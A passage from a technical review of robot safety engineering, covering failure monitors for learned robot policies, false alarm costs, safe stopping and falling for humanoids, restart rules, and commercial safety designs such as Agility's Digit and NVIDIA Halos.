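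- When Xu and colleagues gave a physical robot a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one, or crumpled the towel it had to fold, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run.
- In simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, a monitor similar to *SAFE* had a target of 5% and an actual rate of 26.5%.

Developers can recalibrate in each new setting, but they need successful runs there first. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) instead adds runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. On a physical arm with the π0 policy, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 that rule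 would have scored.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The next table gives results for three monitors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the third, which tracks only how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between plans. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

| Study | Monitor and policy | Failures detected | False alarms | Typical time of the alarm |
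|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | FIPER with its most sensitive threshold; five tasks, two of them physical | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way to the time limit |
| Römer and colleagues | FIPER with a guaranteed threshold; same tasks | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way to the time limit |
| Ahmed and colleagues | MIND; π0.5 on four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues | MIND; π0.5 on a physical arm that puts a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
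| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Progress counter; OpenVLA-OFT in simulation | 88% | 7% | Step 133 of 220 |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Progress counter; π0.5 in simulation | 52% | 7% | Step 129 of 220 |

FIPER's sensitive threshold sets a separate limit for each time step. A run has many chances to cross one of these limits, so the conformal guarantee no longer bounds the false alarms. This threshold detects more failures but raises more than twice as many false alarms.

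MIND has the best simulated result in the table, but its performance fell sharply on hardware. The stove figures come from its best variant, and the main version did not reliably beat chance. In a cup-stacking task, MIND caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. Part of the problem was that operators cut failing attempts short after about two seconds, which left the monitor little to learn from.

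A monitor's accuracy also depends on the policy. Seligmann and colleagues tested their monitor on six physical tasks with two policies, and it was less accurate with π0.5 than with the smaller X-VLA on all six.

### A clock that beats the monitors

Some of the detectors' apparent accuracy may come from how researchers run the tests. A successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one often continues to the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time can therefore separate the two without any sensor data. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot pushing a chair, where a successful run ended at step 16 and a failed one at step 48, so an alarm set to step 24 classifies both correctly.

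They calibrated such a clock with FIPER's own method and compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks.

FIPER did better on a measure that rewards early alarms, where the clock never significantly outperformed it. But when Li and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that useful early warning has still not been demonstrated.

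Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a rule that raises an alarm once a run outlasts 95% of successful ones. MIND reacted 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, while the rule reacted after 49 to 158.

### When most alarms are false

Test sets usually contain many failures, often because researchers move objects to cause them. A policy good enough for a factory would fail much less often, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose it fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor detects 90% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. The monitor catches 9 failures and interrupts 49.5 of the 990 good runs on average, so the share of alarms that are real is

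$$\frac{9}{9 + 49.5} \approx 15\%$$

About 25% of alarms would be real with MIND's rates from simulation, and under 3% with FIPER's most sensitive threshold. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 90% of failures would need a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

If each run takes 30 seconds, 1,000 runs fill a shift of a little over eight hours. If every alarm stops the arm and a worker needs two minutes to check and restart it, the false alarms take up about 99 minutes per shift. A worker who finds nothing wrong five times out of six will probably start pressing restart without looking. If the arm instead slows to half speed for five seconds, each false alarm delays the work by 2.5 seconds, or about two minutes per shift. This is a strong reason to make the first response mild and save the full stop for stronger evidence.

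Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false alarm rate at which stopping and resetting the robot no longer pays. In simplified notation,

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{K}$$

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures detected, S the cost saved by ending a failing run early, and K the cost of restarting a good run for nothing. They assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. In their simulations, where 11% to 14% of runs failed, even a detector that caught every failure instantly could afford a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. The progress counter could afford 1.0% with one policy and 0.45% with the other, but its actual rate was about 7% with both. If only 1% of runs failed, the same costs would leave the perfect detector with about 0.2%.

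A gentler response to alarms, in which the arm froze, put down anything it was holding and backed away before the policy resumed, cut the extra time by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, with the two stronger policies, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing. One monitor saved time in three of six tests with deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often.

The formula accounts only for time. A much higher false alarm rate may be justified where a failure could break something expensive or injure someone.

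### Whether a monitor could be a safety function

These monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt anyone. If an arm bumps a worker and then puts the cup on the shelf, the run counts as a success when labels are based on task completion. A monitor calibrated on such runs could treat the bump as normal.

The miss rate is also far too high. The monitor in the factory example misses one failure per shift, or about 0.12 an hour. To meet even the least strict end of PL d, no more than one in 120,000 of those missed failures could be dangerous. This comparison is rough, but better calibration alone will not close a gap that large. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor has no formal safety guarantee and cannot be the only protection near people.

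A monitor that triggered the protective stop would be at usage level A1 in TR 5469 and would also have to be independent of the policy. Most current designs lack this independence. FIPER reuses the policy's image encoder, while *SAFE* and MIND use the policy's activations, so one misread image can cause errors in both the policy and its monitor.

An independent monitor would need its own sensors, computer and power supply, a model trained on different data, and a direct connection to the safety controller. The safety controller would have to treat a loss of signal from the monitor as an alarm, in case the monitor's computer crashes. A separate vision-language model that judges progress could meet more of these conditions than a monitor inside the policy, but it may make the same errors as a policy built on a similar pretrained model.

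Making a monitor independent of the policy may reduce its accuracy less than one would expect. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, Li and colleagues found that a camera-based monitor added almost nothing to a simpler one that used the robot's movements and commands. An independent computer could measure the movements itself, but the commands still come from the policy. The result also covers only one policy.

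For now, the sensible place for these monitors is outside the safety function, as an addition to the scanner and speed limits.

### Warning times and stopping times

Of these studies, only the MIND study gives a warning time in seconds. Two seconds is enough to stop the robots in the earlier examples. The mobile robot near the wall takes 0.75 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and the arm in the separation example takes 0.5 seconds, including the reaction time.

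But MIND's two seconds of warning are measured back from the moment the operator stopped the arm, not from any harm. Since operators usually stepped in about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, the alarm probably came around the time of the error. In simulation it came ten steps after the error, or half a second at 20 steps per second. That delay hardly matters when the arm has missed a cup, but if the protective stop depended on the monitor, an extra half second of reaction time would add 1.3 metres to the separation distance.

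Computing time can use up the rest of the margin. Xu and colleagues measured about 0.04 seconds per step for their own score and 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 action sequences. The mobile robot travels 2.2 metres in 1.45 seconds. VLA-FAIL adds at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step, but it smooths its inconsistency score to avoid false alarms, so the score takes seven planning steps to reflect half of a sudden jump. If π0.5 needs 78 milliseconds for each plan, those seven steps take more than half a second.

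An alarm can also come in time to stop the robot but too late to save the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated runs from saved points to find the last moment at which the policy had at least a 50% chance of success. Only 14 of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs had such a moment, typically around step 44. The progress counter raised its alarm at step 133 on average. With the freeze-and-retreat response, 33 of the 66 runs had such a moment, typically around step 64.

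The time a humanoid needs to stop depends on what it is doing, and at some moments it cannot stop safely at all. An alarm that the policy is failing is of little use if it arrives at such a moment. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes PRISM, a monitor developed with Siemens that estimates whether the robot could return safely to a neutral standing position. That return may be unsafe if the floor is slippery or the robot is holding an object. PRISM warns the operator when a safe stop may not be possible, whether or not the policy is failing.

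## What a robot should do when its policy fails

An alarm is useful only if the designer has already decided what the robot will do next. Graceful degradation means planning that response as a series of steps in which the robot slows down, drops tasks and finally stops moving, while staying safe throughout. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, the last step is usually to cut the power, but this may be the most dangerous response for a robot that has to balance.

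### Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk

A fail-safe machine stops its task and goes to a safe state when something fails. For example, a saw is fail-safe if its contactor opens when a control wire breaks. A fail-operational machine continues its task after a failure, perhaps less well, so it needs spare components or a second way to do the task.

The minimal risk condition, a term from automated driving, is the state a machine is meant to reach when it can't continue. The remaining risk is acceptable but not zero, as with a car stopped at the roadside. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) choose a stable standing posture with both feet on the ground as the minimal risk condition for a humanoid.

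A humanoid that stops by standing still needs energy and computation to stay balanced. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, contrast this with the "fail-passive" safe state of ordinary machinery, which needs neither. The humanoid's balance control must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

### A ladder of responses

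The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. The times for wheeled robots are calculated for the robot in the earlier example, which travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Ding and colleagues measured the time for a walking humanoid on a Unitree G1.

| Response | Typical trigger | Time needed | Remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A monitor's score rises | 0.5 s to reach 0.5 m/s | The policy can still make the wrong movement |
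| Restrict the task or area | Repeated failed grasps, or a dirty camera | None to refuse a new task; longer to put down an object or leave an area | Hazards outside the restriction |
| Hand over to a backup controller | The policy's next command could make a collision unavoidable | One control period (0.1 s), plus the backup's manoeuvre | Faults in sensors or motors that both controllers use |
| Controlled stop | A person comes too close, or a safety signal is lost | 0.75 s on wheels; 0.3–1.0 s for the humanoid | The robot may still hold a load or press on someone |
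| Power off | A fault in the drives or safety controller | Torque ends almost at once, but motion may continue | Arms sag, loads drop and legged robots fall |

Slowing down first doesn't have to increase the stopping distance. If the wheeled robot brakes equally hard throughout, it travels 0.5625 metres whether or not the designer treats the first half-second as a separate slowing step. But if it then holds its speed at 0.5 metres per second for one second to see whether the alarm clears, it travels another half metre. The safety controller must therefore be able to trigger a stop without waiting for milder responses to fail.

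### When stopping causes harm

Suppose an arm has pinned someone against a table. If the safety controller cuts the power and the joint brakes close, the arm stops moving but keeps the person trapped. Some arms are easy to push away. Agilent's *BenchBot Robot User Guide* says that a person can move the laboratory arm by hand within its plane after the stop command cuts power to the joint motors. An arm with locked brakes needs a release that someone nearby can reach and knows how to use.

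The arm could instead back away under power, but moving the wrong way would squeeze the person harder, and the policy that caused the accident is a poor way to choose the direction. Retracing the last few centimetres of the recorded path is simpler, but it can fail if the person has moved or the position sensor is faulty.

The designer must choose whether a gripper stays closed when the power fails. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load, while one held closed by a spring will keep hold of the load but also of a trapped finger. The arm may sag too without power, which is why Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" emergency stop that leaves the motors on.

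A legged robot can fall or keep moving after it loses motor power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a guide for programmers of the four-legged Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* says that the legs of the company's RBQ quadruped do not lock after power-off, so on a slope or stairs the robot may slide or roll towards anyone who comes to help.

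### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A standing humanoid needs constant motor torque to keep its weight balanced high above two small feet. A category 0 stop removes that torque, and the robot collapses. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the total is roughly 2,000 times the limit used in the Franka experiments for contact with a free hand.

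A category 1 stop must bring the robot into a posture it can hold without power before cutting the power. The robot must finish any step in progress, slow its body with both feet on the ground, and then sit, kneel or lower itself. According to Ding and colleagues, a robot on one foot generally can't freeze, and stopping too abruptly can topple it. The required stopping time is therefore the time the robot needs when the stop begins at the worst moment in its gait.

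Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two kinds of stop for Spot. One cuts actuator power immediately, and the other tries to stop the robot and make it sit before cutting power. In UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure* for a humanoid, the operator fixes the robot to a stand and lifts it before pressing the emergency stop, which works for a routine shutdown but not for an emergency.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a G1 moved small cubes. When something crossed a light curtain or someone pressed the emergency stop, a safety PLC wirelessly commanded the robot to stand still. They also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% per stop.

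The estimated worst-case response time to a person is about 1.1 seconds, based on the measured maximum wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which would raise the total to almost 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers two metres, more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards them.

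Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1, but it seems closer to category 2 because the robot stays powered after it has stopped. The difference matters because the robot can still fall if its balance software crashes after the stop.

### When the balance software becomes safety-related

A safety function includes everything needed to reach the safe state. If the robot has to sit before the power goes off, the software that makes it sit is part of the safety function, even if that software also controls everyday walking.

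Ding and colleagues compare the emergency stop in their humanoid robot cell with a conventional Siemens design. In the Siemens design, detection and evaluation together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and the two contactors that cut the power add 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which puts the total well inside PL e. On the humanoid, a wireless receiver and the robot's balance policy replace the contactors, and neither has a known failure rate. With the same detection and evaluation, the receiver and policy together would have to fail dangerously less than about once in a million hours to meet even the weak end of PL d.

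If the balance policy is a neural network, it makes decisions inside a safety function, which is usage level A1 in TR 5469. A developer who kept the vision-language-action model out of the safety system may therefore still have a learned component in that system. Using conventional control software to sit the robot down would avoid this problem if the software could take over from every state the learned gait produces, but it would still need a safety assessment.

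Designers could also accept that the robot may fall and keep people out of the area where it could land. A power cut could then damage the robot and the floor but not injure people. The safety distance has to account for the robot's height, its forward motion and the time a person needs to cross the boundary, so this method suits a fenced cell better than a kitchen.

### Moments when a robot cannot stop safely

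Sun and colleagues define how safely a robot can stop from a state x as a probability:

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the safe posture in time, without a fall or collision})$$

How safe a state is depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller makes more states safe. To estimate this, researchers recorded a G1 robot picking up an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then started the fallback controller in simulation from many of the recorded moments. In an evenly spaced sample of 6,820 moments, the controller's attempt to stop the robot ended in a fall or collision 35% of the time.

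Most of these failures in simulation were collisions. The fallback moved the arms to a default posture without checking for obstacles, which were close to the arms during picking and placing. A fallback that first withdrew the arms would probably help more than better balance.

PRISM, the monitor trained on these results, correctly identified 94% of the unsafe moments and 70% of the safe ones in five new runs on the physical robot. Sun and colleagues propose that PRISM trigger the fallback before a safe stop becomes impossible. But if it triggers the fallback only once the arms are beside the conveyor, the fallback may cause the collision PRISM predicted. If the stop is not urgent, it would be better to wait until the arms are clear.

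The paper also argues that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, but SIL 2 limits how often a safety function fails dangerously, not the share of unsafe states a classifier misses. In simulation, one setting of the monitor detected 99.4% of unsafe states. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, the monitor would miss about 6,200 in a million hours, while SIL 2 permits one dangerous failure in that time. The same setting also rejected 38% of safe states. Detection fell from 89% to 75% on simulated floors with higher friction, where abrupt braking tipped the robot over its feet.

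### Predicting and softening a fall

When a robot can no longer avoid falling, it may still be able to control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise an unavoidable fall and another to take over the G1's joints and reduce the damage. The first network gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning. In that time, a person walking away would cover 0.66 metres, about half the robot's height, so the warning is more useful for protecting the robot than for protecting people beside it.

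The false alarm rate of 0.06% applies to individual states. The predictor checks 50 states a second, or 180,000 an hour, so this rate would mean 108 false alarms in an hour of operation. A single false alarm can make a working robot fall. The number of unnecessary falls should be lower than 108, because errors probably come in runs and the simulated tests included more disturbances than ordinary walking does. The physical push tests produced no unnecessary falls.

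The next table gives Meng and colleagues' average results from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| What the robot does as it falls | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts, such as head and hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Holds a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damps its joints | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Uses the learned fall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

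On the physical robot, the learned fall policy reduced the peak impulse by 22% compared with damping, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds. The two-thirds reduction in contact force comes from simulation and is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. The fall policy also worked with a different walking controller, but the predictor needed retraining. A gait update can therefore disable the fall warning even if nobody changes the warning software.

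*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) compares a learned falling policy with alternatives including holding the default pose and going limp with no motor torque, as after a power cut. Across 162 simulated combinations of pushes, walking speeds and broken motors, the limp robot did worst on contact force, kinetic energy and joints hitting their end stops. The learned policy had the lowest force and energy, but holding the default pose did best on end-stop impacts. An earlier reward for bracing with the arms had taught the robot to fall on straight arms, which would probably have broken them.

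Padding can protect a robot even when its computer and motors have stopped working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that stiffens on impact. The robot survived more than thirty dynamic falls, in tests that included power loss, whereas one or two caused serious damage without the material. The material reduced peak pressure from 123 to 72 megapascals on the floor, and from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals when an arm hit a punching bag.

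These experiments mostly measure how well the robot survives a fall. A policy that protects an expensive head by turning and landing on an elbow could do more harm to a child standing on that side. For use near people, the training would have to penalise contact with bystanders, which requires knowing where they are.

### Walking on with a broken motor

If a robot can still move after a fault, a fail-operational gait can take it to a safe place. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests a policy on Kyon, a 68-kilogram quadruped, after a joint suddenly loses all torque. The policy infers the fault from recent joint and body measurements, so it needs no separate fault signal.

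*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers the loss of one leg or both hind legs. Movement degrades from a normal trot to dragging the body, which may be enough to clear a doorway. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that an arm's weight shifts the robot's balance and that the failed joint affects what the arm can reach. After such a failure, a robot with an arm should usually give up its task before it moves.

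A humanoid has fewer options because it often stands on one leg, so a failed knee motor can leave it without support. Losing a sensor may be worse, because Meng and colleagues' predictor and fall policy both rely on joint encoders and an inertial sensor in the body. If the gait uses the same inertial sensor, one failure could disable walking, the warning and the protective fall together, though padding or a support frame would still work.

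### Exit states approved in advance

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, considers robots that lose their authorisation to act partway through a movement. This is different from detecting a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Since the right way to stop depends on what the robot is doing, Gill-Lakhowal argues that engineers should approve an exit state for each action before the robot starts.

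If a supervisor withdraws permission before a robot arm starts pouring boiling water from a kettle, the arm can put the kettle back on its base. During the pour, it should first turn the kettle upright and then hold it still, because freezing at once would keep the water flowing and cutting the power might drop the kettle. If a hand moves under the spout, the arm has no time to return the kettle to its base, so the approved response to a hazard may differ from the response to withdrawn permission.

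PackML and ISA-88 define operating states for packaging machines and batch processes. Gill-Lakhowal notes that these standards may already specify suitable exits, though engineers should check that they cover every case. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators.

Engineers would test the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Sun and colleagues' simulations are close to such a test. Their 35% failure rate is good evidence for the argument, because one exit posture did not suit every stage of even a simple task. If 300 random withdrawals all end correctly, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble real use.

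If a robot takes spoken instructions, nobody can approve an exit for every task it may receive. It would be more practical to approve exits by condition, such as one for an empty gripper, one for an open container of liquid and one for a blade. The robot would still have to recognise what it is holding. If it can't identify an object, it should refuse the task before picking anything up.

### Who may restart the robot

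The machinery standards forbid automatic restart after an emergency stop. In Ding and colleagues' robot cell, the same rule applies when someone crosses the light curtain. An operator must clear the area or release the emergency stop button, then confirm the reset on a control panel.

Allowing a robot to move and starting its motion should be separate actions. Boston Dynamics' stop service for Spot requires every registered device to check in on time and permit power, but their permission does not switch on the motors. Since software version 3.3, however, users can run the robot without the service.

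Some protective stops can safely end without human approval, such as when the robot stopped because a person came too close and that person has left. But after a policy failure, the same network in the same scene will probably repeat its mistake. Something should change before the policy resumes, such as the position of the object, the instruction or the policy itself. Rainbow Robotics tells users of its quadruped to find and remove the cause of an emergency stop before operating the robot again.

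Automatic recovery from falls makes this rule harder to apply. *ReLoco* (2026) disturbed a standing humanoid 47 times. The robot stayed up in 5 attempts, fell and recovered in 34, and triggered its hardware protection in 8. In four trials during walking or running, it fell completely, got up and resumed its movement. Getting up took 2.6 seconds on average in a subset of 30 trials, which is too fast for anyone to check first whether the robot is damaged or lying on someone.

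Obstacles make it more dangerous for a robot to stand up after a fall. *ROOF* (2026) reports that a G1 stood up in 95 of 150 attempts beneath boards, boxes, a table and other objects, sometimes by pushing or tipping them aside. This ability is useful in an empty warehouse, but in a shared space a person could be under the object being moved. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) also records successful recoveries with unsafe upper-body contact, so a robot that stands up again has not necessarily recovered safely. Near people, a fallen robot should normally stay down until someone approves the restart.

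Once restart is permitted, the robot must not keep switching back and forth between controllers. The Simplex experiments addressed this with a safety margin or a requirement for progress. A waiting time is simpler. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), which studies a robotic hand that crawls on its fingers, ends fall recovery only after the hand has been nearly upright and slow-moving for half a second. *ROOF* counts a recovery only after three seconds of standing.

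A policy that fails every ten seconds could pass a three-second waiting test each time and repeat the cycle endlessly, so the designer should also limit the number of attempts. After three handovers in ten minutes, for example, the robot could go to its approved exit state and wait for a person. Restarting the software should not reset the handover count.

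## Commercial designs that separate safety from learned control

Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, spent several years working out how to stop a robot that falls over when it loses power. Its published account of this work is a case report, as are other companies' descriptions of their safety systems. Outsiders can learn from such reports why engineers chose a design and what went wrong with earlier ones, but the reports usually give too little detail to check how well the design works. Most of the information also comes from companies that sell robots or computers.

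### Digit's first safety systems

NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Digit's whole-body controller as a foundation model, a large network trained for many tasks. Digit's safety functions therefore have to work alongside a learned controller.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only one functional safety measure, a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication failed. Losing the safety signal may have cut the robot's power, as it would on a fail-safe saw.

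A later version of Digit had an onboard safety PLC that intervenes if the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which works even after a loss of communication, and gave the customer's staff a control pendant so they could intervene themselves. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) adds that the PLC's safety functions meet PL d and that safety signals use FailSafe over EtherCAT. This protocol adds checksums and time limits to messages on an ordinary network, so the receiver can detect lost or corrupted ones.

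As in Ding and colleagues' robot cell, the balance software that carries out the stop is part of the safety function. Agility's history does not identify that software, so it could be the learned whole-body controller.

Agility is also the only source for the PL d rating. The Robot Report attributes the claim that Digit complies with safety standards to the company, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), published four months later, lists the same features without test results. Agility's admission that its robot fell is more convincing because the company had no commercial reason to invent it.

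Agility judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

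### Digit 5 without a fence

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. The company aims for cooperative safety, in which the robot and people share a space but stay a safe distance apart. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes three layers of protection. AI detects people and triggers a stop or an evasive movement, lights and sounds warn those nearby, and an independent safety controller backs up both. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) that the robot can also squat, and that the controller responds in stages when someone comes dangerously close.

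In October, Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the partnership includes a hand-held pendant for stopping a robot and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors.

Squatting reduces the danger if the robot then loses power. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules, almost twice the figure for the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey.

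Digit 5 does not yet have final safety certification. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for the robot's person detection, writes that Agility is using NVIDIA's inspection lab to check the safety software and AI before another organisation certifies the robot. Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026) describes CE marking as a goal for a planned launch in the EU and the UK. General sales should begin in late 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation will already apply. A notified body would have to assess the detector under the broad reading of "self-evolving".

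The release date has slipped. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gave early 2027 as the target for full commercial availability. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the first units would reach customers in December, but at the September launch Agility moved early access to the first half of 2027. The delay does not by itself indicate a safety problem. Ticong also reported that wider deployment would follow once Agility had gathered operating and safety data, so the first customers will help test whether the robot is safe without barriers.

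### Telling a person from a pillar

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says a robot coming down an aisle must first recognise a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. She also says Agility has solved this problem, but she said this before the launch and before any certification.

A laser scanner measures distance and can't distinguish a worker from a pillar or a box. Stopping for all of them may be acceptable for a simpler robot, such as a driverless truck in a wide aisle, but Digit has to walk right up to shelves and conveyors. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a person could cover two metres before the humanoid had stopped. With a similar response time and only a laser scanner, Digit would have to stop for everything within at least two metres, including the shelf it has to unload.

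Engineers can set a fixed arm's scanner to ignore a table that never moves. A walking robot's surroundings change as it walks, and in a warehouse the boxes move too, so its designers need a system that can classify objects, which in practice is usually a neural network. They can still keep the policy that moves the robot outside the safety functions, but those functions now include a second learned system, the person detector. Under TR 5469's scheme, the detector is at usage level A1.

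Agility proposes to measure how well such models perform, identify why they fail, and monitor them in service for new conditions and drift. These steps are sensible, but its account does not include the detector's miss rate or a limit at which the company would take a robot out of service.

### Inside NVIDIA Halos

Digit 5's person detection runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer in NVIDIA Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware, system software and example designs. IGX Thor contains a small safety processor, called the functional safety island, with its own power, clock and connections, so it can still stop the robot if the main processor hangs. The island can execute about 12 billion simple instructions a second, enough to check limits and send stop signals. Neural networks need the main processor, which can perform up to 2,070 trillion low-precision operations a second.

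A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, provides a similar separation in software. It keeps Linux and the AI programs apart from QNX, a real-time operating system that runs the safety-critical functions. This prevents a faulty AI program from overwriting the safety program's memory. NVIDIA also offers a Linux-only version without this partition. At launch, NVIDIA announced early access to both versions for registered developers.

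Halos also includes an open-source example design, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which monitors a workplace through fixed cameras in the building. Its main components are:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Perception pipeline | Neural networks detect and track people and vehicles, and the pipeline turns their positions into events, such as a person entering an area |
| Safety AI Monitor | Detects blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data |
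| Safety Event Integrator | Combines events from several cameras and discards those with low confidence or old timestamps |
| Safety Decision Maker | Sends stop signals, changes the robot's speed, or switches its onboard protection off and on |

The Safety Decision Maker runs on the safety island. It is a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Engineers can check every rule, which they cannot do for a neural network. Isolation protects this program if the networks crash, but not if they send it wrong information.

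### Muting a forklift's protection

Muting means automatically suspending a protective device for a limited time. For example, a light curtain on a packing machine may let a pallet through but must still stop the machine when a person crosses it. ISO 13849 requires other means of keeping people safe during muting, and muting must not weaken the protection the device normally provides.

NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors can mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. The camera system restores its speed as follows:

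1. The forklift crosses a virtual line at the trailer entrance, and the perception pipeline reports that it is inside.
2. If the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the Safety Decision Maker mutes the forklift's onboard protection.
3. When a worker enters the loading area, the pipeline generates an entry event.
4. The Safety Event Integrator checks the event and forwards it.
5. The Safety Decision Maker switches the onboard protection back on.

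The decision to mute depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the forklift is inside the trailer, whether anyone is in the loading area, and whether the camera images are reliable. Only one of the eight possible combinations of answers permits muting, and eight is few enough for engineers to test them all.

If a worker walks in behind a stack of pallets and the network misses them, the Safety AI Monitor may find nothing unusual because the images are sharp and well lit. The Safety Decision Maker receives no entry event, applies its rules correctly to false information and leaves the forklift's own sensors muted, although they might have detected the worker.

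| Event | Onboard protection |
|---|---|
| A light fails or steam covers a camera | Comes back on if the monitor detects the problem |
| A camera loses its connection | Comes back on if the monitor detects the problem |
| The network misses a person in a normal image | Stays off |
| The network detects a person with low confidence | May stay off, because the integrator can discard the event |
| The entry event arrives late | May stay off until a newer event arrives |

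Discarding uncertain detections reduces false alarms, but it is the wrong default while the protection is off. A safer rule would restore the protection unless the system kept receiving fresh evidence that the area was empty. Developers could implement this rule because the checks are customisable.

A worker might also be inside the trailer already. If the system monitors only the loading area, it may treat the area as empty once the worker enters the trailer. Designers would need to count people crossing the trailer entrance or monitor the inside as well.

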